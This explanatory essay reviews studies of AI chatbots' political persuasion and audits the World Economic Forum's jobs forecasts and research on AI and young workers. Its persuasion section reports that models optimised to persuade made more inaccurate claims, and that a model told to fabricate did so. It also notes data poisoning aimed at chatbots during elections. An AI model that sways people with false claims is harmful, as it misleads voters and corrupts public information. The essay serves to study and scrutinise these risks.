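*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted nine minutes and moved participants' final ratings by an average of 9.4 points, relative to those of people who had no such conversation. When the researchers contacted participants in the first experiment a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

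Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points against 8.3 for a model told only to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point, which casts doubt on the common fear that AI will exploit each voter's particular weaknesses. Larger models were more persuasive, but training mattered more than size. In one method, a second model predicted which of at least a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive, and the chatbot sent that one. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching an earlier version of GPT-4o, so a group with little money could build a persuasive chatbot.

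The more persuasive models and instructions also tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told a newer version of GPT-4o to rely on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the estimated effect was 15.9 points and about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims probably weren't what made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Accuracy may have fallen because a model that has to produce over 20 claims in one conversation runs out of good ones.

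Before the 2024 election, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. People who opposed the model's candidate moved more. Likely Trump voters shifted 3.9 points towards Harris after roughly six minutes (Bailey and Torres, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, 2025). The team repeated the experiment in Canada and Poland in 2025, and opposition supporters there shifted by up to 10 points (The Star, *Studies*, 2025). Across the three countries, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

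Vargiu and Nai contrast these results with political advertising, which moves vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison somewhat understates the relative effect of advertising, because someone whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 24 out of 100 will probably still vote for the other one. David Rand, a co-author of both studies, still thinks the shifts are large enough to change a significant share of votes.

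Results from other experiments are more mixed. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored messages nor interactive ones clearly beat a generic message. The much larger British study also found that tailoring adds little, but it found conversation about 40% to 50% more persuasive than a written message. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people led to see ChatGPT as partisan were harder to persuade that they were wrong about economics. An openly partisan chatbot may therefore be less persuasive than one that seems neutral.

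These results weaken the claim that people are hard to persuade, but they do not show that people would choose to talk to a persuasive chatbot. The participants were study volunteers, and those in Lin's experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Suppose one voter in twenty had such a conversation, it moved each of them by 3 points out of 100, and a third of the shift lasted until election day. Average support would change by 0.05 × 3 × ⅓, or 0.05 points, and a rival's chatbot could cancel that. The effect would be far larger if most voters regularly discussed politics with a chatbot that favoured one side.

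### Beyond the 2024 elections

*Cognitive manipulation and AI will shape disinformation in 2026* (Singh and Jagolinzer, 2026), published on the Forum's website in March, still describes a "systemic global crisis" that could destabilise modern democracies. The elections of 2024 and 2025 do not support such a strong description. But *Countdown to the Midterms* (Linzer and Harper, 2025) warns against mistaking the lack of a catastrophe in 2024 for stability, a reasonable warning given how much the technology has changed.

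Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on influence campaigns whose operators used its models. In August 2024, it banned accounts linked to an Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT to write articles and social media comments, some about the US election. Most of the social media posts it identified had received few or no likes, shares or comments.

AI helped the operators write but did not help them reach readers, which fits the argument that distribution is the main obstacle. However, OpenAI can only report campaigns it detects on its own services, so it would miss a group that runs a freely available model on its own computers.

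A more ordinary problem is that voters ask chatbots for information and sometimes get wrong answers. Hendrix (2026) noted in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that millions of people were now using chatbots to look up election information. Kapoor and Narayanan had warned in their review of the 2024 elections that chatbots often got questions about elections wrong and that nobody made this clear to users.

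The argument from demand does not account for these errors, because people who ask a chatbot how to vote want the truth. Some people may also cause such errors deliberately. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) lists data poisoning, in which someone plants false material for chatbots to pick up, among the problems of the 2025 elections. Such falsehoods can reach people who were not looking for them.

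## What the employer surveys forecast for jobs, and how the forecasts fared

The risks report attached no probabilities to its warnings, so the elections could only partly test them. The Future of Jobs Report is easier to check because it collects employers' forecasts for particular years. Where later surveys allow a comparison, employers greatly overestimated how fast machines would take over their work. The totals of jobs created and lost get most of the press coverage, but they are much harder to check and depend heavily on how the Forum scales up the survey answers.

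### From employers' answers to world totals

According to the appendix to the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025), the Forum surveyed senior executives in mid-2024, targeting companies with at least 500 employees. It received 1,043 responses from firms that together employ 14.1 million people.

Respondents named the main roles in their company that they expected to grow, shrink or stay stable by 2030. They also estimated what share of their workforce each group made up and how much it would change. The Forum averaged the answers for each role, counting "stable" as zero, and multiplied the result by the number of employees in that role worldwide, using data from the United Nations' International Labour Organization. For example, if employers expected 10% fewer bank tellers on average and the world had five million of them, the Forum would count 500,000 lost jobs.

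This method leaves out small firms and informal workers, who make up a large part of the workforce in poorer countries. The survey produced enough answers only for roles held by 1.18 billion of 2.76 billion employees, or about 43%. The ILO data on occupations also lacked China, so the Forum assumed that China's mix of jobs matched the global pattern.

The firms that answered employ about 1.2% of those 1.18 billion people, and their plans may be a poor guide to the rest. Farmworkers are the most striking case. The World Economic Forum estimated that the world would have 35 million more of them by 2030, the largest gain for any job and nearly half of the net gain of 78 million jobs. More than 200 million people do this work, and executives of large companies probably know little about hiring on ordinary farms.

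### The five editions

The World Economic Forum surveyed 371 employers for the first edition, according to the executive summary of *The Future of Jobs and Skills* (2016). The Forum expected 7.1 million jobs to disappear by 2020 and a net loss of 5.1 million. It has since published four more editions.

| Edition | Employers (their staff) | Economies | Period | Jobs created | Jobs lost | Net change |
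|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 371 (13m) | 15 | 2015–2020 | 2m | 7.1m | −5.1m |
| 2018 | 313 (15m) | 20 | 2018–2022 | 133m | 75m | +58m |
| 2020 | 291 (7.7m) | 26 | 2020–2025 | 97m | 85m | +12m |
| 2023 | 803 (11.3m) | 45 | 2023–2027 | 69m | 83m | −14m |
| 2025 | 1,043 (14.1m) | 55 | 2025–2030 | 170m | 92m | +78m |

These rows do not form a trend, because the totals cover different sets of jobs. The 2018 total is for large firms outside agriculture, while farmworkers supply much of the growth in 2025. The Forum also described the 2018 total inconsistently. The report applied it to large firms worldwide, but the press release, the World Economic Forum's *Machines Will Do More Tasks Than Humans by 2025* (2018), applied it to the 20 economies surveyed. In the release, the Forum attributed the brighter outlook to businesses' better understanding of the opportunities of technology, but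 that can't be the main reason the forecast number of new jobs rose more than sixtyfold in two years.

Scaling can even reverse the direction of the employers' answers. In the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2020*, employers expected declining roles to fall from 15.4% to 9% of their workforce and growing roles to rise from 7.8% to 13.5%. The loss of 6.4 points is larger than the gain of 5.7, yet the Forum forecast a net gain of 12 million jobs.

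A footnote in the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2018* (2018) suggests why. For that edition, the Forum applied employers' percentages to the ILO's estimate of employment at the start of the period and its projection for the end. If it did the same in 2020, any growth in the total workforce would have raised the number of new jobs and lowered the number lost. Take 1,000 workers who become 1,070 over five years:

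- Growing roles go from 78 (7.8% of 1,000) to 144 (13.5% of 1,070), a gain of 66.
- Declining roles go from 154 (15.4% of 1,000) to 96 (9% of 1,070), a loss of 58.

The ratio of 66 to 58 is almost exactly that of 97 million to 85 million. With a constant workforce, the gain would have been 57 and the loss 64, a net loss. So the net gain forecast in 2020 probably came from expected growth in the world's workforce, not from what employers thought technology would do.

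### Similar churn, opposite results

Job churn is the number of jobs expected to be created plus the number expected to disappear, as a share of current jobs. The net change subtracts the losses instead of adding them. The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2023* (2023) covered 673 million jobs and the 2025 edition 1,180 million, which gives:

- 2023 churn: (69 + 83) ÷ 673 = 22.6%. Net change: (69 − 83) ÷ 673 = −2.1%.
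- 2025 churn: (170 + 92) ÷ 1,180 = 22.2%. Net change: (170 − 92) ÷ 1,180 = +6.6%.

Employers surveyed in 2023 expected about 10 new jobs and 12 losses for every 100 existing jobs. In 2025 they expected about 14 new jobs and 8 losses. The forecast changed from a net loss to a net gain, although total churn was nearly the same.

The Forum itself has described churn loosely. The World Economic Forum's *The future of jobs in the age of AI, sustainability and deglobalization* (2023) said that nearly a quarter of all jobs globally "will change" in five years. Only about 12% of the jobs in the dataset were expected to disappear, and the rest of the 23% were jobs that did not exist yet. The dataset was also far from covering all jobs globally.

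### How much of the forecast is about AI

Surprisingly little of the 2025 forecast is about AI. Employers expected AI and information processing to create 11 million jobs and displace 9 million by 2030. That is about 6% of all the new jobs and 10% of all the losses. The World Economic Forum gave these net figures for the main causes:

| Cause | Net change in jobs by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Wider digital access | +10m |
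| Growing working-age populations | +9m |
| Adapting to climate change and cutting emissions | +8m |
| Trade restrictions, subsidies and geopolitical conflict | +5m |
| Ageing and shrinking working-age populations | +4m |
| AI and information processing | +2m |
| Slower economic growth | −1m |
| Robots and autonomous systems | −5m |

These add up to 32 million, well under half of the 78 million total. The rest must come from smaller causes or from growth the Forum did not assign to any single cause, so the split is rough. Even so, the headline total is mostly a forecast about population, digital access and the green transition.

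AI matters more for particular occupations. It was among the top three reasons for growth in all ten of the fastest-growing jobs. Graphic designers and legal secretaries ranked just outside the ten fastest-declining jobs, where the Forum had never placed either before. Two years earlier, employers had expected moderate growth for graphic designers.

Most of the press reported a different figure. CNN's *41% of companies worldwide plan to reduce workforces by 2030* (2025) led with the 41% of employers who expected to cut staff as AI became able to do the workers' jobs. The Decoder's *Companies prioritize AI training over job cuts, WEF study finds* led with the 77% who planned to retrain their workers to use AI. Both figures are correct, and since they add up to 118%, at least 18% of employers planned to cut staff and retrain workers. In the same survey, 47% planned to move staff from jobs that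 AI disrupts into other roles.

The 41% is a share of the roughly one thousand mostly large employers surveyed, not of "companies worldwide", and it does not measure how many jobs each would cut. It is also no higher than in earlier surveys. In 2018, nearly half of employers expected automation to shrink their full-time workforce, and in 2020, 43% expected to cut staff because of new technology. The wording of the questions changed, so the slight fall may mean nothing, but the surveys provide no evidence that generative AI made employers more likely to plan cuts.

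### How the forecasts fared

The share of work that machines do is the clearest test of the forecasts, because the Forum asked employers for both the current share and the share they expected later. The 2018 forecast for 2025 was 52%, according to Daily Sabah's *Machines to handle over half workplace tasks by 2025* (2018).

| Survey | Machines' share at the time | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 29% | 42% by 2022, 52% by 2025 |
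| 2020 | 33% | 47% by 2025 |
| 2023 | 34% | 42% by 2027 |

In 2018, employers expected the share of work tasks done by machines to rise 13 points, to 42%, by 2022. By the 2023 survey, it had risen five points. The 2020 forecast was further off, implying a rise of nearly three points a year when the share rose only one point between the 2020 and 2023 surveys. In 2023, employers again forecast 42%, this time by 2027.

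The 2025 edition doesn't allow a proper test of the 2018 forecast that machines would do 52% of the work, because the Forum changed the question. Employers now say that people alone do 47% of tasks, technology alone does 22%, and the two together do 30%. If half of the shared work counts as machine work, the machines' share is 37%. It reaches 52% only if all of the shared work counts.

Different companies answered each survey, which could explain a change of a point or two but not a miss this large. The Forum was not unusual at the time. Axios' *Shock report* (2018) noted that its findings broadly matched those of other recent studies by think tanks and companies. Executives probably reported what they planned to install, and plans for new technology tend to run late.

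The World Economic Forum was more frank about this bad forecast than most forecasters are. In its 2023 report, it wrote that companies had automated more slowly than they had anticipated, called the rise in automation since 2020 "negligible", and said that this contradicted the earlier forecast. However, the 2023 survey came only months after the release of ChatGPT, so it is little evidence of how well employers judge language models. They could easily underestimate AI agents in 2025 even though they overestimated robots in 2018.

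The job totals can't be tested the same way, because nobody counts the jobs displaced by technology and other large trends separately from those lost to bad management or recession. The Forum's 2016 forecast of a net loss of jobs across 15 large economies covered only the effect of certain disruptive changes. US employers added more than eight million jobs between the end of 2015 and the end of 2019, but that doesn't disprove the forecast, since employment might have grown even faster without those changes. A forecast limited in this way is not much use to a government planning for 2020.

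The lists of growing and declining jobs are easier to judge, and their record is mixed. Employers have expected clerical work to shrink in every edition, and the 2020 report cited US data showing that these jobs declined between 2007 and 2018. Other predictions were less consistent. Customer service workers moved from the list of growing jobs in 2018 to the list of declining ones in 2020. Mechanics and machinery repairers were on both lists in the 2020 edition, because it ranked jobs by how often employers mentioned them and employers disagreed.

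### What has happened to young workers

Employment data can show effects that executives did not foresee. Researchers usually begin by estimating each occupation's exposure to AI, meaning how many of its tasks a model could do or help with. *Jobs of Tomorrow: Large Language Models and Jobs*, a 2023 paper by the Forum and the consultancy Accenture, made such an estimate by assessing more than 19,000 tasks. Exposure alone does not predict job losses, because speeding up a worker's tasks may make the worker either more valuable or unnecessary.

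Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used payroll records from ADP, which also supplies data for the Forum's jobs reports. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), they compared workers of different ages within the same firms. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

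Other researchers found much smaller effects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no significant effect on either and ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States was not changing much faster than it had during earlier waves of technology.

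These findings are compatible. Workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, so a sharp fall among them would barely move a national average. If companies respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, a study of people who already have jobs would also miss most of the effect. The World Economic Forum (2026) noted that unemployment was stable at 4.9% across the OECD's mostly rich member countries in April 2025. That rate rules out mass unemployment, but graduates could still be having trouble finding work.

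It is less certain that AI caused the fall. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, and such cuts usually affect beginners first. The Stanford team's comparison within firms accounts for shocks that hit a whole company equally, but not for a firm's decision to stop hiring junior programmers for reasons unrelated to AI. All three studies used data from 2025 or earlier, and AI has become far more capable since.

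The Forum's forecasts could not have shown this pattern because they break jobs down by occupation, not by workers' age. A company can stop hiring entry-level programmers and still employ the same number of programmers overall.

In January 2026 the Forum published *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy*, which describes four scenarios for 2030 instead of making a point forecast. The scenarios differ in whether AI advances quickly or gradually and whether workers are widely prepared for it. In the worst case for workers, rapid progress meets poor preparation, and companies automate faster than people can retrain. Scenarios seem a more honest format given the record of the point forecasts, but no outcome can prove them wrong.

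### Retraining and safety nets

Zahidi's main answer to these changes has been retraining. In 2018, she argued that companies should match their automation plans with plans for "augmentation", using technology to help workers do more, and that this required investing in workers' skills. Employers seem to expect little augmentation. In the 2025 survey, they forecast that the share of tasks done by people alone would fall by nearly 15 percentage points by 2030. The Forum attributed about four fifths of the fall to automation and one fifth to people and machines working together.

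In their preface to the 2020 report, Zahidi and Klaus Schwab also called for safety nets to protect displaced workers from destitution. They promoted the Reskilling Revolution, a Forum initiative to provide "better jobs, skills and education to one billion people by 2030". The goal combines three different things, so someone who gets access to an online course could count the same as someone who gains more by finding a better job. The Forum's progress figures have also relied largely on promises by companies and governments about how many people a programme will reach.

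In the 2020 survey, employers reported offering training to 62% of their workers, but only 42% of employees took it up. If that means 42% of those offered it, about a quarter of the workforce (0.62 × 0.42 = 0.26) received any training. Participation has since improved. The World Economic Forum's *Skills outlook*, a chapter of the 2025 report, says 50% of the workforce had completed training, up from 41% in the 2023 edition.

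Employers also tend not to train the workers who most need it. In 2018, just over half of companies planned to retrain only employees in key roles, while a third planned to retrain workers whose jobs were at risk. A company has little reason to train someone it is about to dismiss, so employers' training budgets can't replace public programmes.

Whether public programmes work depends on their design. David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber (2018) reviewed over 200 evaluations of programmes for jobseekers and found that training had little effect on employment in the first year but a clearer benefit after two or three. The best results come from programmes that screen applicants, train them for a specific industry with vacancies and support them throughout. In randomised trials that Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed, such programmes raised the earnings of low-wage workers by roughly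 12% to 34%. They are selective and fairly expensive, so they would be hard to extend to a billion people. They also prepare workers for occupations that employers already identify as growing, which can change quickly, as it did for graphic designers.

In the 2025 survey, 55% of employers picked public funding for retraining as a promising way to improve the supply of skilled workers, more than picked any other policy on the list, and 44% picked more flexibility in hiring and firing. Zahidi's safety nets matter more if employers get that flexibility, because a worker who loses a job may wait two years or more to benefit from retraining and needs an income in the meantime.
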